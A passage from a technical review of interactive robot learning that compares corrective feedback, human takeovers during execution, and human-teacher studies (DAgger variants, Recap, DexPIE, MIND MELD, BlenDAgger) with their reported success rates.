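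Directions can also partly repair a finished policy if its sensors or surroundings change only slightly. Rotating the laser readings by 15 degrees cut the policy's success rate in simulation from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels brought it back up to 82%. But in a building whose narrow corridors and doorways were unlike the training environment, the success rate was 68% without corrections and 61% with unlimited ones, and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. Directly applying the corrections from the program that acted as the teacher raised success to 93%. The teacher's advice was good enough, but the network couldn't generalise from it when the surroundings changed this much.

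### FlowCorrect: nudging an arm out of a near-miss

Many failures in handling objects are near-misses, in which the gripper arrives a centimetre or two from where it should be. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets a person fix these with a virtual-reality controller while the robot runs. The person holds a button and moves their hand, and the software adds the movement to the robot's planned position. When they release the button, the adjustment fades out and the robot returns to its own plan.

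Like a diffusion policy, the robot's policy refines random numbers into a movement. FlowCorrect leaves this policy unchanged and trains a small add-on network to steer the refinement towards the corrected movement. A second small network, the *gate*, checks whether the current situation resembles one that the person corrected. If not, the original policy acts alone.

The researchers gave eight demonstrations of each of four tasks, then chose four starting conditions per task in which the policy often or always failed. Three were inside the area the demonstrations covered. The fourth was just outside it, except in the pouring task, where the fourth condition was a shorter cup. They recorded ten corrected runs for each condition. They also added a few successful runs without corrections and, for comparison, retrained the whole policy on the same new data.

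| Task | Original policy | FlowCorrect | Whole policy retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing a cube | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Pouring | 4 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Turning a cup upright | 0 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Inserting a part | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

In the rest of the workspace, FlowCorrect averaged a 65% success rate over 30 ordinary starting positions per task, against 50% for the original policy and 57.5% for the retrained one. Without the gate, FlowCorrect's average dropped to 54%. A correction that helps in one place can do damage elsewhere, as with Argall's scaling factors, and the gate prevents some of that damage.

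The gate did not reliably distinguish nearby positions that needed different corrections. At one cube position, the robot succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs because it applied the correction for the neighbouring position. With the shorter cup, it still succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs, while retraining the whole policy solved that problem completely.

Welte and colleagues didn't test what extra demonstrations would have achieved. They collected 40 corrected runs per task, five times the number of original demonstrations, and knew exactly where the robot failed. Ten ordinary demonstrations from each of those positions might have worked too. The trial shows that brief nudges can repair known failures, but not that they work better than demonstrations of the same situations.

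### Words and sketches

"More" and "less" are hard to apply when the robot has picked up the wrong object, but a spoken sentence can correct the plan. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used one policy to choose short instructions and another to turn each instruction into arm movements. A person could override an instruction by speaking, and the researchers later trained the first policy on these corrections. On three long tasks for a two-armed robot, this raised success by 20% over the original policy, with spoken corrections as the only new supervision.

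The robot performed only slightly better with a person correcting it live than with the retrained policy alone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main limit was the policy that carried out the instructions. Telling the robot to move left doesn't help if it can't do so reliably, and the words contain no joint commands it could learn from.

In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) control a robot arm with a program written by a large language model, instead of training a movement policy. In their system, ARCHITECT, the program uses ready-made tools for finding objects, choosing grasps and planning motions. When the program fails, a person can say what went wrong, for example that the grasp was too high. The language model uses this correction and a log of the run to rewrite the program, then saves the lesson in a library for later tasks.

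Chen and colleagues tested eight tasks on a real arm, including closing a drawer and folding a cloth. An expert watched up to five runs of each task and gave one correction per run. They then ran the final program ten times, and its success rate averaged 81%. When a vision-language model gave the corrections, the average was 38%. This comparison isolates the human's contribution fairly well, because the rest of the system stayed the same. One advantage they mention is that a person can see when a faulty depth reading makes the gripper release an object too high.

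ARCHITECT also beat π0.5, a large neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. π0.5 averaged 36% on these tasks, though it did better than ARCHITECT on two simple ones, moving a banana and moving a block. This comparison is weaker evidence about corrections, because ARCHITECT had an expert's advice on every task and π0.5 apparently had neither advice nor extra demonstrations.

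Six people then taught the system to stand a cup upright on a table. With the lessons saved from four of them, the system could also place a box upright on a shelf without further corrections. It failed with the lessons from the other two, who had each given only one correction on the first task. Without saved lessons, it failed in all six cases. Six people are too few to tell how many corrections a useful library needs.

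Pointing can be easier than describing a position. With *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a person draws a path on the camera image, marks a target or gives a rough direction. A separate model, trained on 500 recordings of the arm moving around, turns this input into a draft movement. The robot's policy then refines the draft, and the policy's influence grows as the movement goes on.

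The researchers used the steered runs as new training data. After two or three rounds, π0.5's success rate rose by 15.5% on average across three tasks, and human interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60 per run. In a separate test, 20 runs chosen for being short and similar to expert demonstrations improved the policy more than 20 successful runs chosen at random. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users made about as much progress on a bread-insertion task as experienced users, but they intervened more often.

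### Exploration and the teacher's time

A signal that says little about the right action leaves the learner with more to find out for itself.

| Signal | What it says about the right action | What the learner must still try |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good the action it tried was | Other actions, until one is good |
| Comparison of clips | Which clip was better, but not which action made the difference | Many executions, to find what earns the fitted reward |
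| Direction | Which way to change the action | Its own action, adjusted over several rounds |
| Desired state | Where the robot should go next | Random movements beforehand, to learn how it moves |
| Words or a sketch | Anything from a direction to a new plan | Little, if it can already carry out the request |

None of these experiments compared feedback with demonstrations that took the same people the same amount of time. Jauhri and colleagues came closest, because each participant both controlled the system and corrected it. But participants stopped demonstrating when they had nothing new to show and stopped correcting when the learner no longer improved, so the corrections may have taken longer. Also, only the corrected policies could benefit from a teacher who watched them fail.

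Schiavi and colleagues compared directions with demonstrated actions by number of labels rather than by the teacher's time. In their navigation task, directions would save time only if a demonstrated action took roughly five to seven times as long to give as a direction. Their directions took just under five seconds each, so a demonstrated action would have to take more than about 25 to 35 seconds. Someone steering with a joystick can record hundreds of actions in that time. In billiards, where the two kinds of label were about equally useful, a direction would save time whenever it was quicker to give than the exact angle of the shot.

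## Robot trials in which a person takes over during execution

A person can take over from a robot using the same controls they used for the demonstrations, without named operators or a rating scale. This makes takeovers a popular form of feedback in trials on physical robots, and the procedure varies little. The robot runs its policy while a person watches with the controls at hand. When the person sees a failure coming, or has just seen one, they take control, correct the problem and usually hand control back. Software records who was in control at each step. The developer then retrains the policy on the takeovers and the original demonstrations, and the robot runs the new policy.

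When a person takes over, the robot's hand will jump if the person's controls are in a different position. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, avoid this by using small motorised arms as the controls. These arms follow the policy's commands to the robot's arms, so they are already in the right position when the person touches a grip to take over. On their larger robot, the software blends from the policy's command to the person's over two seconds. When the person lets go, the policy makes a new plan from the robot's current state.

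Suppose the wheeled robot drifts 30 cm to the left, and the person takes two seconds to steer it back. At 10 records a second, the takeover adds 20 state-action pairs. The policy's mistake determined where the takeover began, but the person's steering determined most of the later states. All 20 lie between the mistake and the usual path, where the original demonstrations contained no data. DAgger's guarantee relies on expert labels for the states the learner visits, so it doesn't automatically apply here, because the person gives no labels for the rest of the run.

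### Who decides when to intervene

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009), Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso present a method for robots that choose among a few discrete actions. The robot requests a demonstration if its current state is far from every recorded state, or if its classifier isn't confident about which action is right. The wheeled robot would therefore ask for one on a patch of floor where nobody had driven, and also in front of the pillar, where it has plenty of data but the recorded actions differ.

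A classifier can also be confident when it is wrong, so Chernova and Veloso let the teacher correct an action after the robot has taken it. Later methods try to improve how the robot determines when to request help. According to Ai and colleagues, SafeDAgger uses a learned safety classifier to reduce the number of requests, ThriftyDAgger estimates how novel and how risky a situation is, and LazyDAgger reduces how often control switches between the robot and the person.

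In *HG-DAgger* ("human-gated" DAgger), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) let the person decide when to take over. In the original DAgger, software may switch control between the policy and the expert at random, which makes it hard for a human driver to steer well. In HG-DAgger, the person takes the wheel when they think the car is in danger and keeps it until the car is safe. The method did better than both DAgger and behaviour cloning in tests on a simulated car and a real one. It also uses the takeovers to estimate the level of uncertainty in the policy at which its driving becomes risky.

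A person can catch mistakes that the robot makes with high confidence. If the robot wrongly reaches for the sauce bottle but its confidence is high, a method that uses confidence to decide when to request help may not request it, while anyone who knows the task will see the mistake. However, somebody has to watch the whole run.

The person must also decide what to do after taking over. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask operators to step in when failure looks imminent, move the robot back to a familiar state, and then complete the current part of the task. From this, the policy can learn to back away and try again. An operator who instead finished from the awkward position would teach it a different and perhaps harder skill.

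### What the person's silence means

A person who doesn't intervene may approve of what the robot is doing, may have missed a mistake, or may be waiting to see whether the robot recovers. Training methods make different assumptions about what a lack of intervention means.

HG-DAgger trains on the demonstrations and the takeovers, and leaves out every step the policy controlled. This avoids copying mistakes nobody noticed, but it also discards the steps the policy performed well.

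*Robot Learning on the Job* (Huihan Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes Sirius, a method that treats the lack of a takeover as mild approval. The policy learns to imitate its own actions from periods when no one took over, but the person's actions during takeovers get half of the total training weight. The steps just before a takeover get no weight, because they probably caused it.

The table shows how often training would draw on each kind of step in a hypothetical set of 10,000 recorded steps, under the rules Ai and colleagues give for their own versions of these methods.

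| | Demonstrations | Takeovers | Just before a takeover | Other steps by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps collected | 4,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Share if all steps count equally | 40% | 10% | 5% | 45% |
| Share under HG-DAgger | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Share under Sirius | 40% | 50% | 0% | 10% |

The result depends on how quickly people react. Ai and colleagues mark the 15 steps before each takeover, which is half a second at 30 steps a second. If the person needs a second to notice a mistake and grab the controls, the mistake falls outside this window, and Sirius may train the policy to repeat it.

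*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases the reward for reinforcement learning on when a person intervenes. The step that leads to a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0, on the assumption that nothing has gone wrong unless the person steps in. The policy learns to avoid further takeovers. The person needs good judgement about when to intervene but needn't be good at the task, because the policy doesn't have to copy what they do after taking over. A robot that stood still would get the maximum total reward unless somebody took over because of it.

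*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which also uses reinforcement learning. The robot earns a reward when a separate classifier detects success from camera images, and the method infers nothing from the absence of a takeover. Takeovers show the learner useful actions that it might take a long time to find by chance. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots on average succeeded about twice as often and worked 1.8 times as fast as with imitation learning.

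### Takeovers against the same number of demonstrations

The trial by Ai and colleagues is unusual because it includes a control condition with extra demonstrations. Of its eight tasks, two were in simulation, two used a single Franka arm (hanging a mug and inserting a peg), and four used the R1 Pro, a two-armed robot on wheels (packing books, preparing breakfast, putting popcorn in a microwave and turning on a radio).

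Each policy started with 75 or 100 demonstrations. The researchers then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 executions with takeovers. They collected the executions in four rounds of 25 and retrained the policy after each round. Following HG-DAgger, they used only the steps in which the teacher had control. The table gives average success rates.

| Tasks | Original policy | With 100 more demonstrations | With 100 corrected executions |
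|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (2) | 46% | 43% | 91% |
| Franka arm (2) | 26% | 58% | 92% |
| R1 Pro (4) | 15% | 66% | 96% |
| All eight | 26% | 58% | 94% |

The simulated tasks give the best evidence of why the corrections helped more than extra demonstrations. A program that could read the simulator's state planned the movements for both, so the corrections didn't come from a more skilful teacher. A person decided only when the program should step in and when it should stop. Yet when the robot had to open a fridge and pick up a radio, its success rate fell from 40% to 30% with the extra demonstrations and rose to 90% with the corrections. This is probably because the corrections started where the policy was failing, while the new demonstrations repeated what it had already seen.

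The corrected executions probably also added less teacher data. In a separate test on the mug task, three operators were in control for 12 to 20% of the recorded time over three rounds. At that rate, if the runs are equally long, 100 corrected executions contain about as much human control time as 12 to 20 full demonstrations. More teacher actions are therefore unlikely to explain the larger gain.

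But the same number of runs can take a different number of hours. The person also has to watch while the robot is in control, and a struggling robot may take longer than a competent teacher. Ai and colleagues measured how long people were in control but left measuring people's total time to future work. The four rounds of retraining also add computing time. For the large network on the R1 Pro, each training run took about seven hours on eight specialised processors.

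The extra demonstrations were also ordinary ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether takeovers would beat demonstrations with deliberate disturbances, like those in the cupboard trial with DART.

### Does the policy need updating between rounds?

In principle, each policy update exposes new mistakes. A robot that can't open the fridge rarely gets as far as the radio, so its operator has few chances to correct how it picks the radio up. To see how much updating matters, Ai and colleagues compared a single batch of 100 corrected executions of the original policy with four rounds of 25, updating the policy after each round. They made this comparison only in simulation.

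| Task | Original policy | 100 corrections of the original policy | Four rounds of 25, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting strawberries in a bowl | 53.2% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio | 39.6% | 80.0% | 90.0% |

Corrections of the original policy alone produced most of the improvement. On the fridge task, they accounted for 40 of the 50 percentage points gained.

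The remaining 10-point difference is uncertain. The researchers tested each policy in five batches of 50 runs. In one batch, the policy from the single round of collection succeeded 54% of the time and the updated one 90%. Without that batch, the difference would be 3.5 points. The researchers also used the same two trained networks in all five batches, so the results don't show how much the difference would change if somebody repeated the collection and training.

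This is compatible with DAgger's theory, in which repeated rounds matter because a new policy may visit states the old one didn't. If an early policy already gets far enough to make most of the important mistakes, one large batch of takeovers can cover them.

### Whole runs or takeovers alone

Ai and colleagues also compared rules for what the policy should imitate. After four rounds, the success rates were:

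| What the policy learned from | Strawberries | Fridge and radio |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| All steps, with extra weight on takeovers (Sirius) | 78.8% | 71.6% |
| All steps equally | 10.8% | 88.0% |
| Takeovers, through a correction network added to a frozen policy | 46.8% | 19.6% |

On the strawberry task, learning from all steps equally cut the success rate from the original policy's 53.2% to 0.4% after the first round. Ai and colleagues think the policy learned to repeat its own mistakes. On the fridge task, the same rule did almost as well as HG-DAgger, so the danger seems to depend on the task or the network. The strawberry policy was a small diffusion policy trained only on data from that task, while the fridge policy started as π0.5, the large pretrained network.

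Results for a single rule also varied a lot between rounds. On the strawberry task, the Sirius rule scored 78.8% after two rounds, 37.6% after three and 78.8% again after four. With this much variation, two tasks are too few to rank the methods reliably.

In a trial at Carnegie Mellon University, Liu, Tao and colleagues (*Pixel-UMI*, 2026) reached a different conclusion about the policy's own steps. People recorded demonstrations with their own bodies, wearing a headset and camera-equipped grippers instead of operating a robot, and software converted the recordings into robot movements. A policy trained on the converted recordings did well on some tasks but badly on two that involved a lot of contact, folding a cardboard box and putting a jacket on a hanger.

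An operator then corrected the policy as it ran, until the researchers had 60 successful runs of each task. They retrained the policy and collected 60 more. They compared policies trained on the original demonstrations plus either the whole of each corrected run or only the parts that the operator controlled. The scores are the average progress through each task over 20 trials.

| Training data added | Before corrections | After one round | After two rounds |
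|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected runs | 6.8% | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Takeovers alone | 6.8% | 47.3% | 69.8% |

Here, the policy's own steps helped, possibly because the researchers kept only successful runs. Even a successful run, though, can include the mistake that prompted a takeover.

What the original demonstrations recorded may matter more. They captured how the person moved but not how hard the person pressed. To press a flap closed, a robot may need a command that aims beyond the surface, and the movement alone doesn't reveal that command. Every step of a corrected run contains a real robot command and the view from the robot's own cameras. The demonstrations in the trial by Ai and colleagues already contained both, so the policy's own steps had less to add there.

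For the same reason, the rise from 7% to 80% is weak evidence of how well takeovers repair a policy that started with good robot demonstrations. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy on the 120 corrected runs of each task, without the original recordings, it still reached 73%. They point out that the original recordings were useful because successful robot runs of these tasks are hard to collect from scratch, and starting with a policy that already moved roughly correctly made collecting them practical.

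Each round also let the robot complete more stages, so the operator could correct mistakes that came later in the task. Liu and colleagues expect longer tasks to need more rounds.

### Recap: sorting good actions from bad ones

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, a method for telling which of a policy's actions are worth imitating. The researchers developed it at the robotics company Physical Intelligence and use it to train a vision-language-action model, a large network of the same kind as π0.5.

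Recap starts with a second network, the *value function*, which estimates how long the robot needs to finish the task. Each step has a reward of −1, except the last, which has a reward of 0 if the run succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. People judge whether each run succeeded. The value V(o) of an observation o is the predicted sum of all rewards from that point on. If the robot is going to succeed, this is minus the number of steps left.

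The program then judges each action by how much it changed this prediction. The advantage over N steps is

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t).

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 1,000 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the prediction. If the robot instead crumples the shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250.

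The program labels an action "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy receives this label as an extra input while it learns to predict the actions. When the robot later works on its own, the label is always positive. Amin and colleagues call this *advantage conditioning*. The policy can learn from every recorded step, but it learns to associate the bad ones with the negative label.

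For example, suppose the robot has folded a sleeve the quick way in 20% of its attempts and the slow way in 80%. The program labels every quick fold as positive, but only a quarter of the slow ones. Positive folds make up 40% of all attempts, and half of those positive folds are quick. A policy that has learned these proportions will use the quick fold 50% of the time when given the positive label. Another round of attempts can raise that share further.

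But if the quick fold never appears in the data, no label can make it more likely. The robot might find it through random variation in its actions, or a person might show it during a takeover.

Recap labels every action in a takeover as positive, without using the value function. It uses the value function to label the policy's own actions, whether or not a person takes over later in the run. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act well and that taking over disrupts the run. They consider takeovers useful for correcting large mistakes and for showing the robot something new, but not for improving details such as speed.

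### What Recap achieved, with and without takeovers

The researchers first trained the policy and the value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. For each new task, they then trained the policy on demonstrations of that task and used the result as the starting point for Recap. A two-armed robot had to fold T-shirts and shorts, fold a wide range of laundry, make a double espresso with a professional machine, and assemble cardboard boxes. The time limits ranged from 200 seconds for the espresso to 600 seconds for a box.

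On espresso and the varied laundry (tested with button-up shirts), Recap more than doubled the starting policy's *throughput*, the number of successful runs per hour, and roughly halved its failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours.

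Fewer failures alone can't explain a doubling of throughput when the starting policy already succeeds most of the time. If success rises from 80% to 90% and each attempt takes equally long, throughput rises by only 12.5%. The rest has to come from the robot working faster. Speed also prevents failures, since most failures in box assembly happened when the robot ran out of time. Amin and colleagues say takeovers do little for speed, so a large part of the gain probably comes from reinforcement learning on the robot's own runs.

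Two of the experiments didn't use takeovers. In one, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 runs. Success rose above 90% in the first round, and throughput was 50% higher after the second. In the other, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the original policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 runs, it succeeded 97% of the time.

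People still gave feedback in these experiments by judging whether each run had succeeded, which amounts to a critique of the whole run. The results are therefore evidence that critiques can improve a policy without new actions from a teacher, at least when the policy already succeeds some of the time. But 1,200 runs of up to 200 seconds each require up to 67 hours of robot time.

For box assembly, each round had 600 runs without takeovers and 360 with them. Throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment without takeovers, so we can't tell how much the takeovers contributed.

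The version of the paper that Amin and colleagues presented at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026 adds an experiment that removes the robot's own runs from the data but keeps the demonstrations and takeovers. On T-shirts and shorts, the resulting policy did worse than the full method, which shows that the robot's own runs were useful. Measuring the value of the takeovers would require an experiment that removed them instead. Amin and colleagues say that the relative usefulness of the two kinds of data depends on the task, and that using both generally worked best.

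They also compared Recap, using the same data, with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions with more weight on the better ones, and with a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Neither improved much on the starting policy, and both had far lower throughput than Recap. So the learning method can matter a great deal even when the data are the same, and crediting a gain to "reinforcement learning" without saying which kind is too vague.

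### DexPIE: failing, then trying again with help

Takeovers are harder when the robot has a fingered hand instead of a simple gripper. In *DexPIE* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), operators wore a glove and a position tracker to control such a hand. Before taking over, they matched their own hand to the pose of the robot's hand, then pressed a key.

The researchers also changed when people intervene. After the robot fails on its own, they put the objects back as they were at that stage of the task and let the robot try again. This time, the operator takes over before the failure. Each pair of runs shows a bad and a good way to continue from nearly the same state, which makes it easier to train the value function to identify where the failed run went wrong. Starting some runs in the middle of the task also provides more direct evidence about the later stages for training the value function.

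DexPIE uses the same rewards as Recap but replaces the two labels with a number between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(A − q_low)/(q_high − q_low))).

Here q_low and q_high are a low and a high quantile of the advantages in the data, and α sets how sharply the number rises. With α = 4, an action at q_low gets 0.5, one halfway between the quantiles gets 0.88, and one at q_high gets 0.98. Recap would give the last two actions the same label if its threshold were at q_low.

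Liao and colleagues tested three tasks: placing a bottle, putting tissues in a drawer, and lifting a lid to put candy in a box. They started with 114 demonstrations in total and added 157 runs lasting 55.4 minutes. Of these runs, 59 included takeovers and 39 failed. After one round of training, the success rate averaged 37.3 percentage points higher than with cloning, over 50 trials of each task.

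DexPIE also did better than a version of Recap that differed only in its labels, and better than HG-DAgger. But the HG-DAgger policy trained only on the successful runs, so it differed from DexPIE in both data and learning method. On the candy task, starting some runs partway through raised success from 74% to 82% with about the same amount of data. If the researchers again used 50 trials, the difference is only four successes.

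The researchers also tested the effect of having the robot stop to compute each new series of actions during data collection. On the drawer task, the policy trained on those runs succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 84% for the policy trained on runs in which the robot computed while moving, as it would in the final test. Even the learner's own executions can therefore be poor training data if the robot will later run its policy differently.

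### What can take credit for the gains

A takeover adds both new states and new teacher actions to the training data, and several of these trials also added reinforcement learning. The comparisons below come closest to separating the effects of these changes.

| Trial | Most informative comparison | Control with extra demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| I3L | The same program gave demonstrations and corrections | Yes, with the same number of runs |
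| Pixel-UMI | Whole corrected runs against takeovers alone | No |
| Recap | Three learning methods on the same data, and two experiments without takeovers | No |
| DexPIE | Two kinds of label on the same runs | No |

The evidence that new states help is strongest in the simulated tasks of Ai and colleagues, because the teacher was equally skilled in both conditions. But new states weren't enough. The strawberry policy nearly always failed when it also imitated its own actions in those states. The states became useful when the training data included good actions there and left out the bad ones.

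Good actions can also come from the robot's own attempts, as in Recap's experiments without takeovers, where the value function identified them. This works if the policy sometimes succeeds. The box-folding policy in Pixel-UMI initially made almost no progress, so it would have had few successes to learn from, and a person's actions were probably much more important.

None of the four trials had a control trained on the same number of hours of ordinary demonstrations. Hu and colleagues come closer to measuring the teacher's time, reporting that RaC beat the best earlier results with a tenth of the data collection time. Other differences between the systems may explain part of that reduction.

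The missing control would have taken little time in a small trial such as DexPIE. In one of its tests, a demonstration took 32 seconds, so someone could have recorded about 100 more in the 55 minutes that the new runs lasted, nearly doubling the original 114. Setting up the objects between demonstrations would have taken extra time, but the corrected runs required that too.

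## Studies of the people who give the feedback

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *BlenDAgger* that the corrections in robot trials usually come from a few skilled operators, often the researchers themselves. The proofs assume an even better teacher, who can give the right action in any state. Few people who want to teach a robot at home or on a factory floor will be that skilled, so it matters how well less practised people judge and correct a learner.

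### Steering a car that doesn't respond

People steer partly by turning the wheel a little, watching how the car responds, and adjusting. In the simplest version of DAgger, the policy drives while the person only supplies labels, so turning the wheel has no effect on the car. If the car drifts left and the person turns right, the car keeps drifting. The person may then turn further, and the software will record this exaggerated turn as the correct action.

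Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, who developed HG-DAgger, argue that sharing control at random doesn't solve the problem, because the person's steering then works only at some moments, which can feel like a delay in the controls. In their driving simulation, the expert's share of control under DAgger started at 85% and fell to about 44% by the fifth round. The policies became less stable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels had got worse, but the policy's growing share of control had also changed which states the expert had to label.

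### Demonstrations against labels, with ten students

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested labelling more directly in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Ten students who knew some robotics but not the learning methods taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster of four. The arm could only rotate and extend, so each action was two numbers.

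Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller and then taught in two ways, in varying order: giving 40 more demonstrations, and labeling 40 executions in two rounds of 20. To label an execution, the student watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved. Every policy thus learned from 60 runs. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40%.

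To find out why, the researchers asked five of the students to give five more demonstrations each, then to reproduce their own actions in the labelling program. The correlation between the two sets of actions was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension. Because the states came from the students' own demonstrations, the learner's strange positions can't explain the mismatch. However, the students had switched from a game controller to a mouse, which may explain some of it.

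The states the learner reached also caused problems. A policy that has pushed past the cluster may need to reverse, which a competent demonstrator seldom has to do. To study this without human error, the researchers ran simulations with a program as the teacher. Across 100 random grid worlds, a simple linear policy learned more from labels than from demonstrations, while a large decision tree learned equally well from both.

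They also built a task in which labels did worse than demonstrations. A point mass has to reach a target, and it is four times as heavy in one distant region. The teacher uses a different linear rule in each region, but the learner can have only one. The demonstrations never enter the distant region, so a learner trained on them copies the teacher successfully. When the learner runs its own policy to collect labels, it strays into that region, and the labels from there pull its rule away from the one that works in the rest of the task.

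This kind of damage can be permanent. Laskey and colleagues describe a robot that can learn only "always go left" or "always go right". Left is better, but the robot sometimes slips to the right on its first move, and the teacher's best route from there takes two right turns. If it slips a quarter of the time, a single initial demonstration has a 25% chance of containing two "rights" and one "left". The learner then always goes right, and every new execution adds two more "rights" and one "left". Using three initial demonstrations reduces the chance of such a start to 1 in 64.

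### Correcting the corrector

In another simulation, Laskey and colleagues replaced labels at random with a probability of 30%. Both methods still reached the teacher's level, though they needed more data. Random mistakes average out, but a person who always turns the wheel too far makes the same mistake in every label, so more labels from that person won't remove it. A program can, however, measure and subtract a consistent mistake.

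*MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to improve DAgger. The researchers showed 76 people prepared drives in a car simulator and had them turn a steering wheel to show how the car should have moved. A planning program calculated the correct steering for each moment. The researchers then trained a network to predict the difference between a person's steering label and the correct one, using the person's labels just before and after that moment and a few numbers that describe the person's habits. For a new teacher, the method fits only those numbers, using the teacher's labels on the prepared drives.

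Suppose someone turns the wheel to 120 degrees when 90 would be right, and most of their labels overshoot by a third. The network should learn to subtract about 30 degrees from this label. It can also learn that a person reacts late, because its input includes what they did in the following moments.

Another 42 people each taught a car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles, using behaviour cloning, ordinary DAgger and MIND MELD in random order. MIND MELD had improved their labels on the prepared drives by 38%. In the teaching task, cars trained with MIND MELD reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those trained with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those trained with behaviour cloning. MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger tended to be larger for people who gave their labels late, although lateness accounted for only about 13% of the variation in that advantage.

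Ordinary DAgger also did a little better than cloning in this study, with its cars ending up 24.8 units from the ball on average, compared with 28.2 for the cloned ones. Laskey and colleagues found the opposite. One reason may be that their participants had to switch from a controller to a mouse between the two kinds of teaching, while Schrum's used a steering wheel for both.

MIND MELD needs practice tasks that resemble the real one and have known correct answers. Such tasks are feasible to create for driving a car in a simulator with a map, but much harder to create for folding laundry. The participants were mostly students in their early twenties. The method also assumes that a person's habits stay the same.

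### Ratings that come late, shift or tire people out

A person who rates a moving robot also reacts late. Suppose the wheeled robot makes 10 decisions a second and swerves for one second, from step 20 to step 29. The teacher holds down a "bad" button to mark the swerve, but presses and releases it 0.6 seconds late. The mark then covers steps 26 to 35, so six of the ten bad steps go unmarked and six steps of the recovery are marked as bad. At 30 decisions a second, the same delay shifts the mark by 18 steps.

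Software can move each mark back by the person's average delay, but reaction times vary. If the delay varies between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds and the policy makes 10 decisions a second, marks can still be three steps too early or too late. Marking a recording after the run, as in Argall's work, gives the teacher time to find the right steps.

Teachers also change their standards. The virtual-dog experiment showed that they tend to praise progress, so a program that combines early and late ratings may treat the same action as both good and bad. Comparisons avoid some of this inconsistency because the person judges both clips at the same time.

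However, comparisons can be slow. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants watched videos of an assistive robot and expressed their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and free comments in speech or writing took 6 minutes 16 seconds. With pairwise comparisons, participants completed only about 41 before the 30-minute limit, or one about every 44 seconds, and they became very tired. At this speed, the 900 comparisons used to teach the simulated backflip would have taken 11 hours. They took less than an hour, so the length of the clips probably matters a great deal.

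### When novices teach

Inexperienced teachers waste effort on failed demonstrations. According to *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), participants failed at least five times on average for every ten demonstrations they completed. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, at least a third of the teaching time produces no usable demonstration. Guidance from the learning system reduced failures and helped people adapt their teaching, without raising their reported workload.

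Novices' takeovers can make a policy worse. Smith and colleagues asked 14 people, most of whom had hardly ever controlled a robot arm, to correct a robot at one of two tasks, scooping almonds into a bag or putting a can in a cupboard. When the researchers trained the almond policy on the novices' full takeovers, its rate of complete success fell to 0%, whether the novices had corrected the original policy or an improved one.

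BlenDAgger reduces this problem by letting the policy keep some control during a correction. The robot carries out

(1 − α)·(human action) + α·(policy action),

where α is between 0 and 1. If the person steers 4 cm to the right, the policy wants to go 2 cm to the left, and α is 0.25, the hand moves 2.5 cm to the right. The software lowers α when the person pushes hard, when the two actions disagree, or when the policy is in an unfamiliar state. For the novices, α averaged 0.57.

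The novices' blended corrections improved the policy on both tasks, but less than the experts' did. After five rounds of blended corrections from experts, the robot succeeded in 50% of attempts with the almonds and 70% with the can, compared with 15% and 40% after full takeovers by experts. Experience may not explain the whole gap, because the experts used a virtual-reality controller and the novices used a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in six directions. The experts were two of the researchers, so they knew which method they were proposing.

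Telling people what the learner needs isn't always enough. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022), three operators each corrected five runs of a simulated robot fitting a nut over a peg. They then corrected five more with an interface designed to make their corrections fit the existing data better. The starting policy succeeded 13% of the time. The first set of corrections raised this to 24%, 18% and 31% for the three operators, and the second set gave 25%, 23% and 21%. Both sets improved the policy for all three, but the operator who did best without the interface did clearly worse with it. With three people and so few runs, this could be chance.

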